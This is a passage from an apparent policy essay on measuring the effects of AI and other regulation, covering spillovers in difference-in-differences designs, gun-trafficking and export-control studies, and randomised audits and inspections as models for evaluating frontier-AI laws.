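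The table also assumes that attacks are independent. A campaign by one group of hackers against thirty targets is closer to one observation than to thirty, so the researcher should count campaigns rather than targets. If every campaign had thirty targets, detecting a 20% fall would take 392 campaigns, or nearly 12,000 targets, in each period.

Even with enough data, a researcher could not treat the return of access as a simple reversal of its removal. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which is too short for a baseline, so the researcher would have to rely on the weeks after 1 July. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the reported technique, so comparing June with July would show the difference between having no Fable 5 and having a better-protected one. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 in the same weeks at the government's request, as Perez notes, so fewer attacks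 in late June might have had nothing to do with the removal of Fable 5.

Some harms would continue after access ended. An attacker who used Fable 5 on 11 June to find a flaw in a program could still exploit that flaw on 20 June. A restriction can have its full effect on such harms only if it lasts until the flaws are repaired. The suspension could even have increased attacks for a while, because defenders who used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws also lost access.

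Anthropic's records would allow a more sensitive test than public counts of attacks, because requests to a model are far more numerous than successful attacks and each has an exact time. The company could identify accounts that had asked Fable 5 for help with hacking, then measure how often they made similar requests to Opus 4.8 during the suspension and how often they got a useful answer. This would show whether the suspension made misuse harder on Anthropic's models. Tracking attackers who switched to another company's model would require several companies to share their records.

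The effect on defenders may be the easiest to measure, because organisations keep dated records of the flaws they find and repair, and there are many more of these flaws than break-ins. A researcher could track how quickly organisations with Mythos 5 repaired flaws before, during and after the suspension, and compare them with similar organisations that never had the model. Similar organisations would be hard to find, because Mythos 5's users were chosen for their importance to security, but each organisation's own record from before June would help.

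## When a rule also affects those it does not cover

Comparing regulated with unregulated places works only if what happens in one place does not depend on whether the rule applies in another. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. It fails when companies, users or goods can cross the boundary, as they usually can in AI.

Suppose a law reduces serious incidents by 10 in the state that passes it and by 6 in a neighbouring state of the same size, because companies use the same safeguards in both. Difference-in-differences then gives

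(−10) − (−6) = −4

The law has prevented 16 incidents, but the comparison shows 4. Now suppose the neighbour gets no safeguards and 6 of the 10 incidents simply move there:

(−10) − (+6) = −16

This time the law has prevented only 4 incidents in total, and the comparison shows 16. Butts, in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, derives the general result:

Estimate = effect on the regulated places − average spillover onto the comparison group

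A spillover makes the estimate too small if it runs in the same direction as the effect, and too large if it runs in the opposite direction. Checking earlier trends cannot catch either error, because the spillover begins when the law does. Adding comparison places reduces the error. If the 6 displaced incidents all land in one of ten comparison states, the estimate is −10.6, close to the true effect of −10 in the regulated state. But a researcher who looks only at that estimate will not notice that 6 of those 10 incidents moved to a neighboring state.

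### Guns that cross state lines

New Jersey requires a permit to buy a gun, but many of the guns its police recover come from other states. *Firearms Trace Data*, from the federal firearms agency ATF, gives the state of sale for 3,186 guns recovered in New Jersey in 2024, of which only 658 (21%) were sold there. Five southern states, from Virginia down to Florida, supplied 1,305, more than twice as many as neighbouring Pennsylvania, New York and Delaware combined. These figures are a rough guide, because police choose which guns to trace and ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample.

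Guns also move between states along major highways. *Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers* (Roberts, Hoofnagle and colleagues, 2024) covers 526,801 crime guns that police traced to a purchase in another state between 2010 and 2019. More of them travelled north along Interstate 95, the main highway up the East Coast, than the distances between states would predict.

A gun law in one state can change how guns move between states. Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states*, found that states with more gun laws supply crime guns to fewer states and receive them from more. They also cite research on Virginia, which in 1993 limited buyers to one handgun a month. Crime guns recovered in a northeastern state then became less likely to come from Virginia, relative to other southeastern states. Anyone who evaluated the law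 by comparing Virginia with that northeastern state would be using a comparison state that the law may have helped.

*Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research* (Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy, 2025) distinguishes two problems. In a spillover, one state's law changes outcomes in other states, as Virginia's may have done, which contaminates the comparison group. In a bypass, people in the regulated state get around the law by using guns from states without it, which weakens the law's effect at home. Bypass could be large, since in the average state 33% of traced crime guns come from elsewhere.

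The paper reviews statistical methods that allow for interference and finds that they are poorly suited to firearm data. These methods generally require knowing which states affect which, or having some states that the law cannot affect. With guns moving from Georgia to New Jersey, it is hard to find a state that is unaffected, and there are only 50 to choose from. Traces are also slow to reflect a change. In New Jersey, guns were recovered an average of 9.6 years after their sale, so most guns recovered soon after a new law will have been sold before it. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy worry that legislators will dismiss effective laws because of these difficulties.

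*Neighbors Do Matter* (2020), an earlier study of gun deaths from 2000 to 2017, gives some idea of the size of the error. Each additional gun law was associated with 0.6% fewer gun deaths when the study ignored neighbouring states' laws, and 0.9% fewer when it accounted for weaker laws next door. The study describes the first estimate as about 20% too low, although the rounded figures imply something closer to a third.

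### One state's law and every state's law

Interference means that a law no longer has a single effect. Write Y(own law, other states' laws) for a state's outcome. Then

Effect of acting alone = Y(1, none) − Y(0, none)

Effect if every state acts = Y(1, all) − Y(0, none)

Suppose a state has 90 gun homicides a year, 60 with guns bought at home and 30 with guns from other states. A permit law would prevent a fifth of the homicides committed with guns bought where it applies. If the state acts alone, that is 12 of the 60, but 4 of those 12 killers get a gun from another state instead, so homicides fall by 8, or 9%. If every state adopts the law, it applies to all 90 and no state has a weaker law, so homicides fall by 18, or 20%. Even a perfect study of the single state would find 9%, and using that figure to predict the effect of a national law would understate it by more than half.

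Butts draws a similar distinction. The "switching effect" is the effect of one place changing its rule while all others keep theirs, which is what a governor needs to know. The "total effect" compares outcomes in the regulated places under all existing laws with what they would have been if no place had passed any. This is closer to what a national legislature needs, although it still describes only the places that are regulated now.

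Estimating the effect of universal adoption usually requires heavy extrapolation. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) related each state's gun deaths to its own laws and to other states' laws, weighted by the inverse square of distance, so a law 100 miles away counts four times as much as one 200 miles away. The paper estimated that if all 48 contiguous states required permits for all guns, there would be 12.4 fewer gun deaths per 100,000 people than if none did. It attributed 1.8 of those to a state's own law and 10.6 to the laws of other states.

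The total cannot be a realistic forecast, because the actual death rate over the period was only 10.8. No year in the data comes close to universal adoption, so the model extends a straight line far beyond anything observed. The results by type of death are also mixed. Permit laws in other states were associated with far fewer gun homicides but not with significantly fewer gun suicides, which is consistent with an effect on trafficking. Laws that disarm people convicted of violent misdemeanours showed the reverse, with a large association across state lines for suicides and none for homicides. Trafficking does not easily explain that, and the model's estimates may partly reflect other differences between regions.

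One state's frontier AI law might achieve nearly as much as several states' laws together. If California's SB 53 has already changed what companies do everywhere, New York's law will change little when it takes effect, beyond requirements such as its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A study could then correctly find that New York's law had almost no effect, even if the state laws together had achieved a great deal.

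### How AI rules reach beyond their boundaries

AI rules can affect companies and users outside their scope in at least four ways, which bias a comparison in different directions:

| Route | Harm among those not covered | How the comparison makes the rule look |
|---|---|---|
| A company adopts one policy worldwide | Falls | Weaker than it is |
| Rivals copy published safety practices | Falls | Weaker than it is |
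| Users move to models outside the rule | Rises | Stronger than it is |
| Development relocates | Rises | Stronger than it is |

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the first route the "Brussels effect", after the European Union, whose rules companies often follow everywhere. Companies do this when keeping separate versions costs more than following the strictest rule in every market. It has happened with AI. OpenAI extended the rights that Italy had demanded to the rest of Europe, and Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 applied to Americans as well as foreigners. Nvidia, by contrast, made separate, weaker chips for China. Safety testing looks more like the first two cases, since a model tested for California is the same model in Texas. But this argument about costs does not measure what SB 53 changed outside California.

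Smaller companies may copy published safety frameworks, since they can do so for free. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack changed what other developers did, but that is not evidence about a disclosure law, because SB 53 did not cover the attack. A researcher could check for copying by looking for passages in small developers' frameworks that first appeared in a large developer's, though both might have taken them from the EU's code of practice.

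Ordinary users can switch models quickly, as most of the programmers in Hua's study did during the suspension of Fable 5. There is less to go on for attackers, who do not label their work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model of what they might do. If a group finds an adequate substitute for a restricted AI model at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is

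1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a restricted model at a rate of 0.95 per year, and defenders with fewer resources at a rate of 0.70. After a year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would have a substitute. Someone who counted only misuse of the restricted model would conclude that these attackers had stopped, when most had switched to a substitute. The restriction would also have delayed the defenders longer than the attackers. These rates are assumptions, though, and casual attackers may have no substitute at all. Commey compares four ways of releasing or withholding a model, and each is best under some assumptions.

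If an AI law drove developers from one state to another, comparing the two states would exaggerate the loss. Ten research teams moving from California to Texas would change the gap between the states by 20, even though the country had lost no teams. Opponents of state AI laws often predict that developers will leave, but there is reason to doubt this, because moving an office to Texas would not take a company below SB 53's computing threshold.

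### Export controls on China

Studies of American export controls on China measure substitution much better. The controls had strategic as well as protective aims, since they were meant to keep certain technology from China's military and, increasingly, to slow the country's technological progress. The studies therefore measure trade, revenue and inventions, and none of them shows whether anyone became safer.

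The clearest design uses a 2007 rule that required licences for exports to China of certain civilian products with military uses. A draft had listed 77 product categories, and officials removed 18 of them after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the removed ones. The first group's purchases of controlled goods from the United States fell in value by 89.5% relative to the second group's. Their purchases of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

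The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, though only from about 0.02 per firm a year to about 0.09. If these estimates are right, the rule encouraged development of the technologies it was meant to withhold.

The removed products are a good comparison group but not a random one, because officials chose them partly by whether China could buy them elsewhere. When the researchers matched each affected firm to a similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in research spending did not. Combining difference-in-differences with synthetic control gave estimates of similar size, but most of those for innovation lost significance in the smaller sample. The result for suppliers has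 a further problem, because the researchers identified suppliers from sales records that begin in 2014, and a firm that had successfully developed a replacement was more likely to be selling it by then.

Since then the United States has relied heavily on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare 149 listed firms with a large group of unlisted ones. Listing reduced revenue by 58% and employment by 33%. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, which measures a firm's ability to meet its debts. Albertson and colleagues conclude that the controls shrink firms but don't usually put them out of business.

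That conclusion partly reflects how the sample was selected. China had 1,227 entries on the list, but the study included only firms with at least three years of accounts after they were added, so it misses any that collapsed quickly. The data also do not show whether a firm moved its business to a new company that was not on the list. Suppose a firm's revenue falls from 100 to 42, but its owners set up a second company with revenue of 40. The study would record a fall of 58, although the owners' total revenue fell by only 18.

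The unlisted firms may not be a clean comparison either. Albertson and colleagues cite research showing that American exporters reacted to listings by dropping other Chinese customers too. This would shrink the comparison firms and make the effect of listing look smaller than it was. Unlisted competitors may also have won business from listed firms, which would make the effect look larger. Nobody can tell from the 58% estimate which error is bigger.

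Trade data show both kinds of spillover at once. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, used monthly exports from seven major producers to study American controls introduced between 2020 and 2023. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. American chip exports to China fell by between 21% and 36%. Exports of chip-making equipment from the other producers rose by 66%, with large differences between them:

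| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −37.7% |

Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's fall to its close ties to American chip companies, which make it more responsive to American policy. Elsewhere, Chinese buyers apparently turned to suppliers that the controls did not bind. Using European exports as the comparison group for American ones would therefore have been a serious mistake. The study found no significant change in American equipment exports. If they did not change at all while European exports rose by 139%, the comparison would show a fall of 58% (1 − 1 / 2.39).

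Substitution probably doesn't account for all of the 66% increase. China was expanding its chip industry anyway, and buyers may have stocked up because they expected Japan and the Netherlands to introduce their own controls, as both did in 2023. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups, the estimate fell to 37%. The data end in August 2024, so it is unclear whether purchases dropped after buyers had stocked up.

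The evidence that the controls pushed developers towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is much weaker. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often people copied, or "forked", language-model projects on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week (about one extra fork every seven weeks) in the series they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the series they associate with the United States.

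Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they assigned a fork to China if it happened up to hour 17 of the day and to the United States if it happened later. In Universal Time, which GitHub uses, the "Chinese" hours include the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. They make up 18 of the 24 hours, so a rise spread evenly over the day would appear three times as large in the Chinese series. That is not enough to explain a twelvefold difference, but other factors may have contributed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy events. One of those policy events, the CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidised American chip-making. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, and it should not count as evidence that restricting a technology drives users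 to open models.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to measure how exposed each place is to a rule instead of recording only whether the rule applies there. For an AI law, exposure could be the share of a country's AI use that depends on companies the law covers:

Exposure of country i = w_i1 × D₁ + w_i2 × D₂ + …

Here w_i1 is developer 1's share of AI use in country i, and D₁ is 1 if the law covers that developer. By this measure, California and Texas are almost equally exposed to SB 53, while countries that rely more on Chinese open-weight models are less exposed. Suppose incidents fall by 9 in a country with 90% exposure and by 5 in a similar country with 50%. The estimated effect of full exposure is

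(−9 − (−5)) / (0.9 − 0.5) = −10

The estimate depends on an accurate measure of exposure. As in Roberts and colleagues' highway example, a simple measure such as distance can easily leave out something important. Countries that use different models probably differ in other ways too. If the rule makes users switch models, it also changes their exposure, so the researcher should measure exposure using market shares from before anyone expected the rule.

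Another remedy is to choose comparison places too far away for the rule to affect them. Butts groups places into rings by their distance from the regulated area, estimates the spillover in each ring, and uses only the places beyond the last ring to estimate what would have happened without the policy. He applied this method to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that brought dams and cheap electricity to part of the American South from the 1930s, and found that earlier estimates of its long-run effects were about 40% too small for farm employment and 40% too large for manufacturing employment. These errors are consistent with the programme drawing farm workers out of nearby counties as well as its own, and attracting factories that would otherwise have opened just outside its borders.

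A study's conclusion can depend on whether it compares the places a policy covers with nearby places or distant ones. Researchers disagreed about the effects of Empowerment Zones, poor American neighbourhoods where the government offered incentives to businesses. One study compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Another compared them with areas that had applied and been rejected, most of them far away, and found that the zones reduced poverty. Butts points out that both results make sense if the zones also helped the streets next to them.

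Distant places are usually less similar to the regulated one, so parallel trends are harder to believe, and excluding nearby places leaves fewer to compare. Distance may also not be enough to avoid spillovers. Jardim, Long and colleagues found in *Boundary Discontinuity Methods and Policy Spillovers* that the effects of three local minimum-wage increases spread so widely that even regions not next to the city were doubtful comparisons. An AI model reaches every country with an internet connection on the same day, so a "distant" unit would have to be something like a developer that serves a different market and shares no staff, safety methods or customers with the companies under the rule. A developer that isolated is unlikely to resemble a company like OpenAI, which makes it a poor comparison.

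If no comparison is clean, the researcher can still set limits on the effect. Let k be the spillover as a fraction of the effect on the regulated place. It is positive if others benefit and negative if harm moves to them. Then

Effect on the regulated place = estimate / (1 − k)

Suppose the estimate is −4, and the researcher is confident that k lies between −0.5 and 0.6. The true effect is then between −2.7 and −10. For two places of equal size, the combined effect is (1 + k) times the true effect, so the law prevented between 1.3 and 16 incidents in total. The range is wide because an estimate of −4 is compatible both with a law that mostly moved harm from one place to the other and with one that protected both places.

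The limits are also only as credible as the range for k, which has to come from outside the comparison. Even the sign of k is not safe to assume, since European and Taiwanese exports moved in opposite directions in response to the same export controls. As k approaches 1, the upper limit grows without bound. If a company applies one safety policy worldwide, k is 1, and comparing its regulated and unregulated users would give an estimate of zero whatever the rule achieved.

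## Writing rules so that their effects can be measured

The single start date, missing baseline and confidential incident reports make SB 53 harder to evaluate. Legislators could have avoided much of this difficulty without changing what the law requires companies to do.

### What to settle before a rule starts

The easiest improvement is to collect baseline data. A reporting law can require each company's first report to include the previous year's incidents, under the new definition. Companies that kept poor records can't do this reliably, so it is better to start the reporting duty a year before the safety duties. Most of the jump in reports caused by the new mandate will then come before the safety duties begin, so evaluators are less likely to mistake it for an effect of those duties.

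A baseline still gives only a before-and-after comparison. To estimate what would have happened without the rule, evaluators need some companies to start later, and a lottery is the fairest way to choose them. Suppose a rule covers 12 developers, and the regulator draws six to start in January and six to start in July. If the first group averages 3 incidents per company from January through June and the second averages 4, the estimated effect is one fewer incident per company. Because the groups were chosen by chance, the evaluator does not have to assume parallel trends. Two groups of six can still differ by luck, so the baseline remains useful. This comparison also cannot measure effects that take longer than six months to appear.

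If delaying a rule is unacceptable, the regulator can vary the order of the duties instead. Half the companies could begin with outside audits and half with wider incident reporting, and a year later all of them would do both. This works best for outcomes that only one of the duties is likely to change.

The rule should also name its main outcome, and who will measure it, before any results exist. This limits the analyst's choices, as pre-registration does. If the legislature later changes the definition of an incident, companies should report under both definitions for a year. If the old definition gives 20 incidents that year and the new one gives 50, an evaluator can multiply earlier counts by 2.5 to make them roughly comparable with later ones.

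Evaluators also need the individual reports, because yearly totals do not show which company had an incident or when. Statistical agencies let approved researchers work with confidential tax and health records under supervision and check the results before publication. A state could handle incident reports the same way.

Finally, a regulator can choose at random which companies to inspect. It can then learn how common violations are among all companies, including those that nobody has complained about, and compare the inspected companies with the rest.

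### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than it cost to take the required samples, so some were probably making up their readings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, mostly textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random came under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors'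 readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more than inaccurate ones.

The engineers repeated some readings under the old system too, which showed how unreliable it was. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeated readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit, like the French firms that declared 49 employees. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

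Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced these by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately, because the regulator punished large violations most severely. The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the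 legal limits hardly changed.

An evaluator who relied on the audit reports would have reached the opposite conclusion. Reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher under the new rules because auditors were hiding less of it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. A state that copied only the random assignment of auditors might not get the same result.

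### Workplace inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Injuries there often fall afterwards even without an inspection, because a bad year tends to be followed by an ordinary one. In 1993 California required its workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, to choose some workplaces for inspection at random. The state wanted to improve compliance and did not plan an evaluation, but random selection made it possible to measure how inspections affect injuries.

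*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that Cal/OSHA had randomly selected for inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The study found no significant effect on employment, payroll or sales, but the 95% interval for sales ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so it could have missed a sizeable fall in sales.

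The source of the injury figures mattered as much as the lottery. Levine (2012) explained, in testimony to Congress under the same title, that inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and order employers to improve them, which raises the recorded number of injuries. The study therefore used workers' compensation claims, which employers have the same reasons to report before and after an inspection.

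The study was not a true randomised trial because the researchers did not have the list of firms that entered the draw. Instead, they compared each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. A review by the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason. Extracting the inspection data from an unfamiliar magnetic tape format and matching them to other records took five years, according to Harvard Business School's *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012). A regulator could avoid both problems by saving the full list of entrants, the result of each draw and the later outcomes in a usable format.

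The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did select workplaces at random. Each local office stated how many inspections it could manage, and software drew that many workplaces by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Being selected for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% (p = 0.07).

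This estimate understates the effect of an inspection. Only about 80% of the workplaces drawn were inspected within four years, and 24% of those not drawn were inspected within the following three. Dividing 3% by the 56-point difference gives about 5%, although this is rough because the two groups were inspected at different times. The injury figures also came from the federal safety agency's data, so better record-keeping after inspections could have hidden part of the decline. Even so, a sample 16 times larger than California's produced a smaller and less certain effect, so 9.4% should not be treated as typical.

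Neither inspection study measured the full effect of safety regulation. As Levine told Congress, the California comparison misses any improvement that the threat of an inspection causes, because that threat affects both groups.

### Randomising models, audits or tests

These studies show that regulators can use lotteries, and that independent measurements can reveal what companies hide in their reports. Studies of AI rules could not match their sample sizes. Pollution and workplace injuries are also common enough to count directly, unlike the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

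If a regulator randomly picks three of six developers to follow a rule, there are only 20 possible selections, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. Randomising models instead of developers gives many more. For example, if each developer releases four models a year, the regulator could randomly choose two of them for an extra outside safety assessment before release. Each developer's models can be split in six ways, so across six developers there are 6⁶, or 46,656, possible selections.

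The larger number of draws does not guarantee a precise estimate. If the share of dangerous requests that a model helps with varies by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between models from the same developer, the standard error after a year is

5 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 2.0 points

The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 5.7 points. After three years and 72 models, it could detect an effect of about 3.3 points.

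Randomising models can also understate the effect of assessments. If an assessment finds a flaw in one model, the developer will probably fix it in the next model too, even if that model isn't selected for assessment. This benefits the public, but it shrinks the measured difference between assessed and unassessed models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how AI affects people's work, advises researchers to choose a unit of randomisation that contains such spillovers. Here that unit would be the developer, but then there would again be only six units to randomise.

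Randomising parts of an audit would answer the narrower question of whether auditors are more accurate when the state chooses and pays them. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. If each of six audits had five parts, such as protection against theft and testing for biological-weapons risk, a regulator could randomly assign 15 of the 30 parts to auditors the state chose and paid, and let the company choose the auditors for the rest. A third team would have to recheck a sample from both groups, because an auditor who reports more problems may be stricter without being more accurate.

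The smallest unit a regulator can randomise is the individual test. Suppose a developer publishes 40 test results for a model, and the regulator announces in advance that outsiders may repeat 20 of them, chosen at random. The regulator then repeats some of the other 20 as well, without warning. If the published figures understate dangerous behaviour by 1 point on the first set and by 4 on the second, the prospect of a recheck improved accuracy by 3 points. The true improvement could be larger, because the same staff run both sets and may become more careful with all of them. A similar spillover occurred in Gujarat, where auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

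### What current AI law provides

| Law | What it will produce | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A review of the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that | Models released before 2 August 2025 have two more years to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly anonymised incident totals, and yearly advice on whom the law should cover | None at the start; companies added later, if the definitions change |
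| California's SB 813 | Criteria for approving independent assessors, and yearly reports from those assessors | Companies that volunteer for assessment and those that do not |
| California's AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors by January 2029 | None |

The EU AI Act's review clause requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. These items describe how the Act is working administratively, and none of them measures harm.

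The extra time for older models comes closer to a phased start. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and a model released a week earlier would have had until August 2027 to comply. But developers knew the date in advance and could choose when to release, and later models are generally more capable. A developer may also apply the same safety practices to its older and newer models.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*. If the legislature changes the definitions to cover more companies from a known date, evaluators could compare those companies with ones still outside the law. They would need baseline data from both groups, which SB 53 does not require.

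Governor Newsom signed the two laws on auditing in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets a deadline of 1 January 2028 for the approval criteria. Moses gives the deadline as 1 May 2027, perhaps because the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs agencies to speed up this work.

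Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary, so any comparison of assessed and unassessed developers would suffer from self-selection. A developer that expects a good result has more reason to seek an assessment, especially since a court may consider it if someone later sues over harm. Levine described the same problem with a federal programme for safe workplaces. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but they need a below-average injury rate to join. The assessors' yearly reports will not help much either, because the law requires them to cover methods, funding and governance, but not the results of each assessment.

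SB 813 also keeps part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An assessor can take payment from the company it assesses, although the payment cannot depend on the result. Gujarat's safeguards barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the authorities strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant could still look for a more lenient auditor, and SB 813 lets developers do the same with assessors.

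Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from conducting audits covered by state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit, but the final law forbids it only during the audit. The rules take effect for every auditor at once, so there is no comparison group. A regulator could still use the register to pick auditors at random and recheck their work, if the state also kept a list of the audits they perform.

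None of these laws includes a lottery or guarantees researchers access to confidential reports. California could still add both to its next rules. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that the governor planned an order to let agencies prepare for new AI laws before the laws pass. Agencies could use that time to collect baseline data.

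### Objections to experimenting with regulation

A lottery for start dates leaves some people without protection for longer. Suppose six developers each have one serious incident a year, and a rule would prevent a fifth of those incidents. Delaying the rule for three developers by six months would allow 0.3 extra incidents on average (3 × 0.5 × 0.2). A legislature might accept that to find out whether the rule works. If the incidents could be catastrophic, the rule should apply to every company immediately, and the lottery should decide only who gets additional checks. When a regulator has too few inspectors to visit everyone, some companies have to wait with or without a lottery.

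Random checks are less effective than targeted ones because they ignore what inspectors already know. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which doubling the inspection rate at some plants by adding random visits raised compliance only slightly. The paper's simulations suggest that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as random ones. At that ratio, a regulator that made ten of its 40 targeted inspections random would see the total reduction fall by a sixth, from 120 units to 100. The random inspections allow a reliable comparison, and the regulator can limit the loss by keeping most inspections targeted.

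Companies may also argue that it is unlawful to treat them differently by lottery. Courts have allowed governments to introduce policies in stages. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), an American appeals court let New York test work rules for welfare recipients in selected districts. In the *Arcelor* case (2008), the EU's highest court accepted an emissions trading system that at first covered steelmakers but not producers of aluminium or plastics. Neither case involved a lottery among direct competitors, so a challenge could still succeed. A statute that expressly authorises the lottery would be safer. Randomising models or audits would also reduce the unfairness, because every company would face the same chance of extra work.

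Gaming is a more serious problem with six developers than with 473 factories, because one company can change the overall result. A developer might take special care while it knows researchers are watching, then relax. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors would visit and could have switched on pollution controls for the day, so the engineers came unannounced. AI regulators could likewise test the version of a model the public uses, at unpredictable times and with unpublished questions. They should keep testing after the official study ends to see whether the improvement lasts.

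The last objection is that AI changes too fast. The California study appeared six years after the last inspections it covered, and a similar delay would make most findings about a particular AI model useless. The trial guidelines recommend fixing the model version during a study, but a regulator cannot do this for a whole industry. It can instead hold a new draw for each release, so that the models with and without the extra assessment always come from the same period. It can also publish results as they accumulate, but repeated checks of the data require a stricter significance level. Checking four times at the usual 5% level gives an overall false positive rate of about 13%, while using a 1.8% level each time keeps it near 5%.

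Regulators can also choose questions whose answers will last. A measurement of how well one safeguard blocks hacking requests may be out of date within months. Evidence on whether auditors report more honestly when the company cannot choose them should stay useful for much longer, because the answer depends mainly on auditors' financial and career incentives.
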